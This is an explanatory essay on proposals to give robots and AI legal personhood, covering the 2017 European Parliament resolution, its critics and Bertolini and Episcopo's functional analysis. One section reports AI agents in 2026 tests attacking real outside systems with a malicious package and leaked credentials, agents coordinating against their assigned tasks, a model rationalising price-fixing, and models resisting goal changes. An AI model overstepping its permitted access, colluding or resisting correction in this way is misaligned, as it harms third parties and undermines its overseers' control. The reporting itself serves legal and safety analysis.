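# Electronic personhood for robots and AI: the analysis of Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo

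## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017, and how it was received

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which a robot would itself be responsible for the damage it causes. The idea entered European politics on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider it for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots". No EU law has created such a status, but the request started a long dispute among lawyers, engineers and philosophers. Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, two scholars of private law in Pisa, think that in much of this dispute people confused the question of what a machine is with the question of what legal form might be useful for dealing with it.

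### Legal subjects and legal objects

A legal subject can hold rights and duties. It can own a house, sign a contract, sue and be sued. A legal object, such as a house, is something that subjects hold rights over. Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the status of being a legal subject. Human beings have it because they are human, and legislatures also grant it to some non-human entities, such as companies.

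Suppose three people set up a delivery company. The company owns the vans, employs the drivers and owes the rent. If a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company, which pays out of its own money. In a limited company, the founders normally lose no more than they put in. The law treats the company as a person because this is convenient, though nobody thinks it has a mind, and human directors act on its behalf.

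A robot is currently a legal object, so someone harmed by one has to sue a human being or a company. Machines can still do things with legal effect, as when a program concludes a sale for its owner. Pagallo (2018), a legal scholar in Turin, complains that policy makers often confuse this "legal agenthood" with personhood. Pagallo wants them to seriously consider new forms of agenthood for AI robots in contract and business law, but to reject full legal personhood for the foreseeable future.

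### What Parliament asked for

The request appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution on robots in general, from surgical robots to drones. Parliament gave its reasons on liability in the recitals, the lettered clauses at the start of the text. It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world "independently of external control or influence", and added that this autonomy is purely technological. Parliament argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be treated as a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user (recital AB). The existing rules on fault apply where a maker, owner or user could have foreseen the harmful behaviour and avoided it (AD), but a robot that learns from its own experience may do things that nobody foresaw (AI).

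Parliament thought product liability law would not fill the gap. Under the EU directive then in force, the victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them, and Parliament read the directive as covering only manufacturing defects (AH). A robot that learned dangerous behaviour after leaving the factory might have no such defect. Parliament concluded that once robots take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules will no longer identify who must pay (AF). It had a similar concern about contracts, since some machines choose counterparties and negotiate terms themselves (AG).

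This argument has a weak step, because unforeseeable behaviour defeats claims based on fault but not every claim. Parliament conceded in recital AD that makers, operators, owners and users could face strict liability, under which they must pay compensation without proof of fault, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the accident. Parliament gave little explanation in the recitals of why a broader strict liability would fail.

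Parliament was in any case cautious about the present. In paragraph 56 it held that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Then, in paragraph 59, it asked the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" when assessing future legislation, and listed six:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, on the model of car insurance;
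- (b) a compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance does, among other uses;
- (c) limited liability for makers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to such a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, with one-off or periodic contributions;
- (e) a public register in which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the fund's limits and the names of the contributors;
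- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Options (a) to (e) would make money available when a robot does harm, and only (f) would make the robot a legal person. The difference is smaller than it sounds, though, because a registered robot with a dedicated fund and published limits on liability already has much of a company's financial structure.

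### From the draft to the vote

The earlier draft was bolder. It was written by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg and the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text for a parliamentary committee. In *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, her draft of 31 May 2016, Delvaux (2016) proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including paying for damage, and did not leave their creation to the long term. She also wanted the compensation fund to be able to receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. In the recitals, she called for rules on how a machine could itself be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or something new.

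The final text of February 2017 dropped most of this. It removed the references to robots' rights and earnings and added the words "in the long run". The recital on responsible machines became one about the liability of "various actors". Delvaux's draft had reduced the other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy increased, but paragraph 56 of the final text reverses this and increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. It also requires a human to be responsible for now, a requirement absent from the corresponding paragraph of the draft.

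The Legal Affairs Committee made at least some of these changes. It adopted the text on 12 January 2017, with 17 of the 21 members present voting in favour, according to Genethique's *European Parliament* (2017), an article on a bioethics campaign site hostile to the proposal. Delvaux presented the committee's version two weeks later in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The liability recitals in that version are already essentially in their final form.

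Published counts of the plenary vote differ. The European Parliament's *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017), the Estonian version of its same-day press release, gives the result as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Both counts show a large majority, but members were voting on a whole package on robots, so the result is poor evidence of how many wanted electronic persons. Delvaux was disappointed because a coalition on the right had refused to take up the possible effects of robots on jobs.

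Parliament had not made law either. The Commission could decline Parliament's request, and the European Parliament's press office noted that it would then only have to explain why. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the Commission's side had already pointed out in the debate on the resolution that existing EU legislation on machinery and product safety applied to robots.

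### The opposition

Before the vote, Nathalie Nevejans, a lawyer at the University of Artois, studied the draft for the European Parliament's own policy department and urged members to resist calls for "a legal personality based on science fiction". In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI. It feared moral hazard, because a maker would have less reason to prevent accidents if the robot paid for them, and liability law would then lose its preventive effect.

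Industry was also unenthusiastic. A statement in The Robot Report called the new status unnecessary. Its drafters disliked even the milder options of compulsory insurance, a fund and a register, which they thought would burden small firms with costs and bureaucracy for no benefit.

The best-known protest came in March 2018, when the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans appealed for signatures to keep electronic persons out of the strategy. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries that spring, among them the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a legal scholar who had signed. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quotes the signatories as saying the status would be "ideological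 and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

Parliament had supposed that self-learning robots might make it impossible to establish who is liable. The signatories objected on technical grounds, saying that this view overrated even the most advanced robots of the day, rested on a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning, and was partly influenced by science fiction and sensational press announcements.

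The signatories' legal objection was that none of three possible models for robot personhood would work. If the model were the natural person, robots would acquire human rights, such as dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, which would clash with the rights of human beings under the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. The model of the legal entity, such as a company, presupposes human beings who represent and direct the entity, and the signatories held that a robot has none. The Anglo-American trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, demands specialised skills and also ultimately depends on a human being.

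The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the human-rights argument against the status was circular, because it amounted to claiming that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. Hughes agreed that the robots of 2018 had no moral standing but objected to ruling it out for future ones. The robot ethicist Kate Darling opposed the status on other grounds. She said that it would give manufacturers the wrong incentives, and that unpredictable behaviour is not new, since cats also make autonomous decisions and nobody holds them legally responsible.

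RENFORCE Blog reports two further doubts raised at the Utrecht seminar. Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU has the power to create a new kind of person, given that its competence in this field rests on the needs of the internal market. The second doubt was that Parliament's definition of autonomy is hard to apply. Even the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, could be described as "taking decisions", and no robot is free of external influence if somebody had to build it.

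The Commission did not propose electronic personhood in its strategy of April 2018. Parliament later changed its position. In a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In a resolution on intellectual property the same day, it called legal personality for AI inappropriate and said it would harm the incentives of human creators.

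### The work in Pisa and the two readings

Bertolini and Episcopo belong to DIRPOLIS, the institute of law, politics and development at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. The school had worked on robot law well before Parliament did, coordinating RoboLaw, an EU-funded project led by the jurist Erica Palmerini. In 2014 the project published guidelines on regulating robotics, to which Bertolini contributed.

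In paragraphs 53 to 55 of the resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person able to minimise a risk instead of the person who was negligent. Bertolini calls his own proposal the Risk Management Approach, and Parliament may have taken the term from him. The dates allow this, since the term is missing from the draft of May 2016 and he published an article on insurance and risk management for robots that year. But Parliament credited nobody with the term, and its list of preparatory materials contains nothing from Pisa. The two ideas also differ, since Parliament offered risk management as an alternative to strict liability, whereas Bertolini would make the best-placed party strictly liable.

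Three months before Parliament's reversal, Bertolini discussed electronic personhood at length in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study for the same Legal Affairs Committee. He begins with the wording. "Electronic personhood" was not a legal concept in any member state. A legislator who picks a new term normally means a new thing, which suggests a status unlike a company's, perhaps with rights and duties specific to robots. But legislators sometimes only rename something that already exists. Italian law replaced parental "power" with parental "responsibility" because the old term suggested dominion over children, although courts and scholars had by then largely changed its meaning. The 2017 resolution also contains no list of robots' rights.

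Parliament's proposal can be read in two ways. On what Bertolini calls the ontological reading, a sufficiently advanced machine is a legal subject because of what it is, a being somewhere between things and humans with rights and duties of its own. On the functional reading, the machine remains a product, and the law gives it a fictional personality like a company's for practical purposes such as handling claims. Bertolini rejects the ontological reading and leaves the functional one open for particular classes of applications. He sees no point in asking which one Parliament intended, since the resolution is not binding. The drafting history offers some evidence for the functional reading, because members deleted the references to robots' "specific rights" and earnings. But they kept a recital on the "nature" of robots, which gave critics some basis for suspecting the ontological reading.

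Bertolini replies that some of those critics attacked only the first reading. They feared that a machine with legal personality would be equal to a human being and have the same rights. That fear can be answered by stating plainly that machines are products, and it is not an objection to giving them the kind of legal personality companies have. This seems right as an answer to the letter's human-rights argument, since legal personality does not give a company the right to marry or vote.

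It does not answer the rest of the letter. The signatories did consider the company model, and rejected it on the ground that no humans stand behind a robot. That claim is doubtful, because robots have makers, owners and operators, and the register in option (e) would have listed the contributors to each fund by name. The Economic and Social Committee's point about moral hazard also concerns consequences, and Bertolini says little about it except that the Committee did not explain its reasoning. He accepts that electronic personhood would be superfluous for the vast majority of existing technologies. But he rejects a single verdict on all technologies, whether from these critics or from the Commission's Expert Group, which also advised against the status in 2019, as "too bold and insufficiently justified".

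## Whether advanced machines are legal subjects by nature

Bertolini rejected the ontological reading of "electronic person" in 2020, and he and Episcopo published the full argument in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022). They argue that nothing in the way present machines are built or work makes them legal subjects. They are answering several writers, mostly philosophers, who think that learning machines can no longer be classed as tools.

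### The case for treating machines as subjects

A delivery robot that learns its own routes through a city might start cutting through a courtyard and knock over a child, even though its programmers wrote no rule about courtyards and its owner never ordered the shortcut. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of such learning machines are in principle unable to predict what the machines will do, and so are neither morally responsible nor liable for it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, because the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them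 responsible.

Even if the gap exists, holding the robot responsible for the child's injuries requires some reason to think that a robot can do wrong. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered one in 2004, with three criteria for being an agent. Interactivity means that a thing responds to its surroundings, as the robot does when it brakes for a pedestrian. Autonomy means that it can change its state without an outside stimulus. Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which it operates, as the robot did when it revised its route. On this view, an agent that can cause moral good or harm is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. Floridi later defended this "mind-less morality" in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014).

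Bertolini and Episcopo place the philosopher David Gunkel's book *Robot Rights* (2018) among works that see legal standing for machines as the next step in a long series of corrections. Legal systems first recognised human beings whom they had wrongly excluded, and have since begun to recognise animals, rivers and idols. This history gives the argument some support, because Roman law treated slaves as property and lawyers of the time could have confidently said that a slave was an object. Gunkel also doubts that a list of a being's inner properties can settle its status, and pays more attention to how people relate to it.

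### Blame and liability

Bertolini and Episcopo begin their reply by separating moral from legal responsibility. Legal philosophers disagree about how far law depends on morality, but Bertolini and Episcopo think that even those who link the two most closely would not derive a legal rule directly from a moral judgement. Under strict liability, people already have to pay for harm without being blamed for it. For example, the keeper of an animal may have to compensate someone it injures, on the principle that whoever benefits from a risky thing should also bear its costs.

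This answers half of Matthias's claim that makers and operators are neither morally responsible nor liable. Even if they are not morally responsible, they may still be liable. If the owner profits from the deliveries, the law has a reason to make the owner pay for the child's injuries, whether or not anyone foresaw the shortcut. The moral half is harder to dismiss, since someone may have to pay even when nobody is to blame. Bertolini and Episcopo reply that the people behind the robot are still responsible for its goals, its design and the decision to let it choose its own route.

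Bertolini and Episcopo apply a traditional test to whether the robot itself could be to blame: a person deserves blame only if she controlled what she did and was aware of what she was bringing about. To assess control, they distinguish strong autonomy, the ability to choose one's own ends and act towards them, from weak autonomy, the ability to choose, without supervision, how to reach an end that someone else has set. The robot chose the courtyard only as a way to deliver parcels, which was an end people had set for it. They think learning makes no difference because a learning machine only adapts its methods to its environment.

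Bertolini and Episcopo define awareness as recognising that a situation raises a moral problem, and they deny that machines can do this. They also do not expect programmers to supply this ability easily, because people disagree about which principles to encode, and ordinary language leaves gaps between what a designer tells a machine and what the designer means. Moral and legal norms also conflict and have exceptions, so it is hard to specify in advance how they should apply.

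Bertolini and Episcopo object that Floridi and Sanders avoid these conditions by redefining moral agency, without showing why anyone should accept the new definition. They also say that Floridi and Sanders equate moral responsibility with the ability to cause moral effects. This does not match Floridi's later version of the account, in which artificial agents need not have responsibility. But correcting this does not help advocates of personhood much, because an agent without responsibility cannot fill the responsibility gap Matthias describes.

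The control condition also has a weakness. Bertolini and Episcopo set aside the problem of determinism for human beings and assume that people have some freedom. Yet they take it as evidence against a machine's control that its environment and available data determine its choice, although prior influences also shape how people choose their deepest ends.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Bertolini and Episcopo wrote about the machines of 2022. Some of today's AI agents work for many hours without supervision. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret data from a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration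 had left a connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. It identified two faults. The models were reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and their reasoning was biased, in that they read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers then re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its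 target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The models chose harmful means to an end that people had given them. This is weak autonomy in Bertolini and Episcopo's sense, though a far more dangerous form than a robot choosing a route. The evidence is limited because Anthropic was assessing its own products and warns that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal everything behind its actions. A separate incident at OpenAI is harder to classify. METR, an AI evaluation group, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents developed shared aims out of their assigned tasks, and that some risked failing their own task to help the others. Agents that do this are no longer just choosing means to their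 own assigned ends. But the group's aim still came from the tasks, so this is weak evidence that the agents chose their ultimate ends.

The distinction between strong and weak autonomy also omits the possibility that a machine acquires an end that it did not choose and that nobody meant to give it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) regard such unintended goals as the default for advanced AI, and cite experiments in which existing models resisted human attempts to change their goals. Bertolini and Episcopo could still say that such a machine does not control its ends, but they could less easily argue that the programmers are responsible because they set those ends. They would have to base that responsibility on the programmers' decision to train and release the machine.

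Bertolini and Episcopo's claim about moral awareness has held up less well. They had in mind programmers writing ethical rules into a machine, whereas current models learn from text and can discuss the ethics of a case fluently. Anthropic reports that in a business test, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then rationalised taking part in it. If awareness only means recognising that a moral standard applies, this model came close to having it. Bertolini and Episcopo also argue that moral agency requires consciousness, but they concede that it is uncertain how anyone could detect consciousness or how much of it an agent would need. This argument is therefore weaker than the one about control.

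If a strongly autonomous machine appeared, the ontological argument would seem to favour making it a legal subject. Bertolini's 2020 study for Parliament would instead ban such machines. A ban would leave open what a court should do with a machine built illegally. In their 2022 paper, Bertolini and Episcopo similarly argue that a machine with essentially human features could receive a status like a human being's only if there were no functional reason against it. They would therefore let consequences decide even in the case where a machine's nature should matter most.

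### Persons, things and sanctions

Some lawyers want a new category between persons and things. Bertolini and Episcopo attribute this idea to the American legal scholar Ryan Calo and reply that no such category is possible, because an entity either can hold rights or cannot. A company is a subject in the legal relation where it owns property and an object in the one where shareholders own it, so it does not fall between the two categories.

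The logic is sound, but it excludes less than it appears to, because a subject may hold very few rights. Bertolini and Episcopo themselves mention that embryos are not natural persons, though the law may give them particular rights, such as a right to inherit. A legislature could likewise give a machine a single right or duty. Calo's intermediate status would then exist in practice, even if lawyers called the machine a subject.

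Legal responsibility is meant to make people follow the law by threatening them with sanctions. Bertolini and Episcopo think this threat works only on beings that are aware of their own existence, have preferences and can freely coordinate their actions to satisfy them. A machine that does not fear sanctions has no reason to change its conduct, so holding it responsible would be useless.

This is a good reason not to make machines liable, but a poor test of who is a legal subject. A newborn baby is a legal subject simply because it is human, although no sanction deters it. The tests of control and awareness have the same problem, since all three concern whether a machine can answer for harm it causes. None of them covers whether anyone could harm or wrong the machine, which matters to many advocates of robot rights. Bertolini and Episcopo say that their inquiry is about accountability, but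 they conclude more broadly that nothing about machines justifies giving them rights or duties.

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, dispute the premise that sanctions cannot affect a machine. They consider future AI systems that make long-term plans to pursue their own goals, and do not assume that these systems are conscious. Their model is a game in which humans and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each side receives 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other nothing. If both attack, each receives 1,000. Each side therefore gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

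Threatening this AI with punishment is useless, because it already expects its owners to switch it off or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein agree with Bertolini and Episcopo up to this point, but they argue that the AI has nothing to lose because it has no legal rights. If it could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, courts could fine it or bar it from certain transactions. Repeated trade would also make peace worth more to both sides than victory in a single conflict.

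If this is right, it is partly circular to argue that machines cannot be subjects because sanctions do not affect them, since their not being subjects is part of the reason sanctions have no effect. But Salib and Goldstein's alternative depends heavily on assumptions. They chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledge that others would produce a different game. Even with rights, their model has two stable outcomes, peace and mutual attack, and a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade with humans at all. It is also unclear what agents like those in Anthropic's tests, whose only goal was to finish an exercise, would lose from a fine. Because Salib and Goldstein defend rights by their effects on human safety, their argument is functional and does not show that any machine is a subject by nature.

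### Who is bound when software makes a sale

Suppose a tyre dealer uses a program to negotiate with customers, and one night the program sends a garage a message accepting its offer for forty tyres. Lawyers in the continental European tradition could classify this message in three ways:

- It is a legal fact if the law attaches consequences to it as a mere event, whether or not anyone intended it.
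- It is a mere act if the program intended to send it, but the legal consequences follow whether or not the program wanted them.
- It is a juridical act if the program sent it in order to bring about the legal consequences, here a binding sale.

A contract requires a juridical act. If the program intends nothing, its message on its own is only a legal fact. Bertolini and Episcopo still find a binding sale, because they compare the program to a human representative. A representative may negotiate every term of a contract that binds the person she represents, and only that person needs full legal capacity. The dealer decided to sell tyres and started the program for that purpose, so the sale binds the dealer. The sale would bind the dealer even if the program did have intentions, so a court could enforce the contract without settling what the program is.

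Bertolini and Episcopo extend this reasoning to accidents. An employer pays for damage caused by an employee who is just as autonomous as the employer, and parents may have to pay for damage their child causes. Since the law already holds people liable for other human beings, over whom they have limited control, it can also hold them liable for machines.

This is their best argument against the responsibility gap, because it shows that autonomy does not prevent the law from making someone else pay. But it does not show that machines are objects, because the representative, the employee and the child are all legal subjects. Bertolini and Episcopo even note that a child who understands what she is doing can be liable herself. The examples show that the law can deal with the contracts a machine concludes or the harm it causes without making it a subject.

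### Robots as products

Bertolini classified robots as objects in his 2013 article "Robots as Products". He and Episcopo repeated the classification in 2022, arguing that people design and make robots to serve human needs, so ordinary product liability applies to them. On this view, the responsibility gap is only apparent, because someone designed, released or used the machine. If a machine learns, its maker should complete the training before putting it on the market, and should not sell it if it never becomes predictable enough to be safe.

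Bertolini and Episcopo justify the producer's liability on the ground that the producer has "full control" over what the product does. The incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this, since Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The harm also occurred during testing, so keeping a machine in development does not by itself protect outsiders.

It is still easy to identify who was behind the machines. Anthropic trained the models and ran them without the safeguards of its released products, as is standard in such tests, and an outside partner built the evaluations. The incidents therefore support Bertolini and Episcopo's claim that the gap is only apparent, but undermine their main explanation for it. They would do better to rely on the principle they apply to dangerous things and animals, that whoever benefits from a risk should pay for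 the damage it causes.

Anyone who calls a robot a product is also making a claim about what it is, which is a problem for those who want to decide on legal personality by its practical effects alone. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, then at the same Pisa institute as Bertolini, had described this problem in *Legal Fictions and the Essence of Robots* (2018). He examined work by the legal scholar Jack Balkin and by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her co-authors. Both take a "pragmatist" approach, in which lawmakers ask what a legal status would achieve and leave aside what a robot essentially is. Fossa noticed that both still describe robots as tools and give advice that fits this description. Balkin wants the law to concentrate on the people who use robots, and Bryson opposes a status that might help those people escape responsibility. Fossa admits that this match does not prove that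 their view of robots determined their advice.

Fossa also argues that people instinctively attribute feelings and intentions to robots, more than they do to companies or ships. A law that called robots persons, even as a technical fiction, could strengthen this habit, and lawmakers who want to correct it need a view of what robots really are. Fossa does not rule out electronic personality, but he urges great caution and doubts that legal convenience should be the only criterion. Bertolini and Episcopo insist that a limited legal personality would imply nothing about a machine's moral status. That is true in law, but Fossa is concerned with how people outside the courts would understand the word "person".

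## Whether the law could grant machines a limited personality for practical purposes

A company, like a machine, is not a legal subject by nature, but the law treats it as one. Whether the law should also treat some machines this way depends on what legal personality does for a company and whether any machine needs that. Bertolini addressed both questions in his 2020 study for the European Parliament.

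### What legal personality does for a company

Three people could run a delivery business without making it a legal person. They could all sign every lease and employment contract, or appoint someone to sign for them. Forming a company is simpler because it gives drivers, landlords and customers one party to contract with and, if something goes wrong, to sue.

Legal personality also brings asset partitioning, which keeps the company's property separate from the founders' own. If one founder fails to repay a personal loan, her bank cannot seize the vans, because the company's creditors come first. She also cannot withdraw her third of the assets whenever she likes. The company's lenders can therefore expect the vans to stay in the company.

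Bertolini thinks limited liability encourages investment, because investors would hesitate to fund companies if everything they owned were at stake. EU law requires companies to publish some facts in a register, including who may represent them, their capital and their accounts. States can tax companies differently from people, for instance by giving them allowances for research.

Belgium and France even hold companies criminally liable. So many people may share in a large organisation's decision that prosecutors cannot identify one culprit, and a penalty on the company removes the profit from the offence. Bertolini takes this to show that the law can punish an entity without implying that it has a mind or moral status.

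### The same functions for a machine

Bertolini imagines an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice) that serves many users over the internet. Outside firms retrain it for particular clients, and it also changes through use. Someone harmed by its advice may not be able to tell which of these firms caused the error.

If the system were a legal person, the victim could sue the system itself. The legislature could require it to hold a minimum amount of capital, carry insurance and be listed in a public register. The firms that built and trained it would hold shares in it and split its income and losses in proportion to them. They could then settle among themselves who was at fault, for example by cutting the dividend of the firm whose component failed. The system could keep some of its earnings to pay future claims. If several firms disputed who owned an invention it had produced,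 it could hold the patent and distribute the proceeds.

These firms could also found an ordinary company to run the system. Bertolini accepts that this might work just as well, but he doubts that they would all join voluntarily, since a chip maker has little reason to share profits and liabilities with a software developer. A legislature could require them to join. It could also give electronic persons their own rules on capital, tax and disclosure. The EU did something similar in 2003, when it created the European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives that work across borders. For example, such a society must put at least 15% of any surplus into a reserve before it pays anything to its members.

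Compulsion and special rules are advantages, but a legislature could have both without making the machine a person. It could require the firms to form a special type of company to own the machine. Bertolini does not explain why the machine would be a better legal person than this company.

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to get much the same result under existing law. In 2015 he argued that some US states allow a limited liability company to continue to exist without any members. Someone could found such a company, bind it by agreement to do whatever an algorithm decides, and then leave. The company would be the legal person, but software would run it. Bertolini cites this as an example of a functional status for machines, but it fits badly with his other aims because a company without members has no owners to list in a register and nobody to contribute more capital.

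### Trading software

Bertolini's most concrete candidate for registration as an electronic person is software for high-frequency trading. These programs follow several markets at once and place large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. When prices become uncertain, they tend to sell their holdings aggressively, which can deepen a fall. Some analysts suspect that many such programs acting together have contributed to market collapses.

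Suppose a software house writes a trading program with money from an investment fund and a bank. Under Bertolini's proposal, they would have to register the program as an electronic person. Bertolini and Episcopo would have the register state which tasks the program may perform and, where relevant, whom it represents. If the legislature copied the rules for companies, the register would also show the program's capital, its accounts and the people entitled to act for it. The fund, the bank and the software house would have a position similar to that of shareholders in a company.

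After a sudden market crash, a regulator who had traced suspicious orders to this program could look up whether it had exceeded its permitted tasks and who had a financial interest in it, without first reconstructing the contracts between the three firms. The regulator could also demand payment from the program's own capital.

Most of this benefit comes from the register. Cars have number plates and registered keepers without being legal persons, and in 2017 Parliament listed the register and electronic personhood as separate options. Personality would add a single defendant with its own money, which could leave the regulator worse off. If the program's capital ran out, a fine that the fund could easily have afforded might go unpaid. The example therefore supports registering trading software much more strongly than making it a person.

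### Deciding class by class

In their 2022 paper, Bertolini and Episcopo set conditions for granting machines legal personality. A legislature would have to choose a specific class of applications and identify a legal need, such as simplifying legal relations, making a system and its backers traceable, or separating assets and limiting liability. Giving rights and duties to the machine would have to meet this need better than giving them to the people behind it. The status would be narrow and would not imply that the machine had moral standing.

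How advanced the machine is hardly matters on this test. Bertolini and Episcopo give more weight to the size of the market for an application, and to failures in that market, than to whether the machine can learn. A fairly simple trading program might meet their conditions even if a very capable household robot did not.

Bertolini and Episcopo insist on separate classes because AI applications have so little in common. Medical errors and road accidents fall under different liability rules today, and Bertolini sees no reason to merge those rules because doctors and cars both start using AI. He and Episcopo therefore object to Parliament's reversal in October 2020, when it called personality for AI unnecessary because people are nearly always behind the harm. They reply that people are also behind everything a company does, and that lawyers could describe any company as a bundle of contracts,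 but that this does not make its legal personality useless.

This refutes Parliament's reasoning, but Parliament may still have been right that no class of machines needed personality in 2020. Bertolini and Episcopo defend an option for the future, and they have not shown that any existing class of machines meets their conditions.

*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an article on the same reversal, goes further and recommends a new "digital person" for AI in general. Its main argument is that someone harmed by AI would face one identifiable local entity instead of a developer, a deployer and a user, possibly in three different countries. Each field of law, from tax to employment, could then develop its own rules for this entity. The article concedes that some people might use the status to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and that lawmakers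 should perhaps withhold it in those areas. This is a large concession, since road accidents are among the cases where victims would most need someone to sue.

### The case for exclusion

Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued in 2017 that personality for AI would be "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". Like Bertolini and Episcopo, they regard legal personality as a fiction, think a legislature can grant some rights and duties without others, and want to judge any grant of personality by its consequences. But they expect the consequences to be bad, because people would use robots to shield themselves from liability. They also fear that a robot with no human principal and no money could violate someone's rights and leave that person without a remedy.

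The main precedent for Bryson and her co-authors is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the creditors had contracted only with the Council. The Council was a legal person and owed the money, but the creditors could not recover it. Bryson and her co-authors think electronic persons would produce more cases like this, since a court facing a new kind of legal person has few precedents to rely on.

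In its 2019 report, the Expert Group found no need for the status, because even the harm done by fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons, human or corporate, should bear. It also warned that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay claims, and that these funds would in effect cap liability. Victims with larger losses would then try to sue the people behind the machine, which the Group called "piercing the electronic veil".

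Bertolini accepts most of the first reason. Makers and operators of AI are usually companies already, so another legal person would often add nothing. He rejects the second, arguing that people abuse every legal form and the law responds by policing the abuse. When owners misuse a company, courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make them pay its debts. A legislature can also require a dangerous business to deposit enough money in advance to cover the damage it might plausibly cause.

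Courts are less reliable here than Bertolini suggests. He quotes the rule from *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case. A taxi had injured a pedestrian, who sued a man with shares in ten companies, each of which owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance. The court stated the rule but found that the pedestrian had not alleged enough to make the man personally liable. A fleet operator could likewise create a separate electronic person for every robot and give each one very little capital. Money deposited in advance is the better safeguard, because the victim does not have to persuade a court to make an exception.

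Bertolini also notes that liability caps already exist. A 1952 convention limits what aircraft operators owe to people on the ground, and a 1960 convention limits what operators of nuclear installations owe. When he was writing, a draft before Parliament would have capped compensation for harm from high-risk AI at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage. These examples are an answer to the objection that caps are unacceptable in themselves. They also show that a cap does not require legal personality, since the conventions limit operators' liability without making aircraft or nuclear installations legal persons.

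His objection to a single verdict on all technologies is fair as a criticism of the Expert Group's general wording. But the Group's worry about underfunded legal persons applies to any class of machines that can do more damage than their capital would cover, so a legislature would have to address it separately for each class.

### The problems of companies

The Brazilian private lawyer Sergio Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, objects to the comparison with companies. He argues that defenders of electronic personhood write as if legal personality worked well for companies, although it causes well-known problems there.

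Limited liability treats all creditors alike. A bank that lends to a mining company can protect itself by renegotiating its terms, but people living below the mine's dam cannot. Large businesses also operate as groups of many companies. The law treats each company as a separate person even though the group is a single economic unit, so the company that owes compensation may not be the one that has the money. Avila Negri does not think that piercing the corporate veil solves this, and he adds that a legislature can set up a compensation fund for robot accidents without creating a new legal person to own it.

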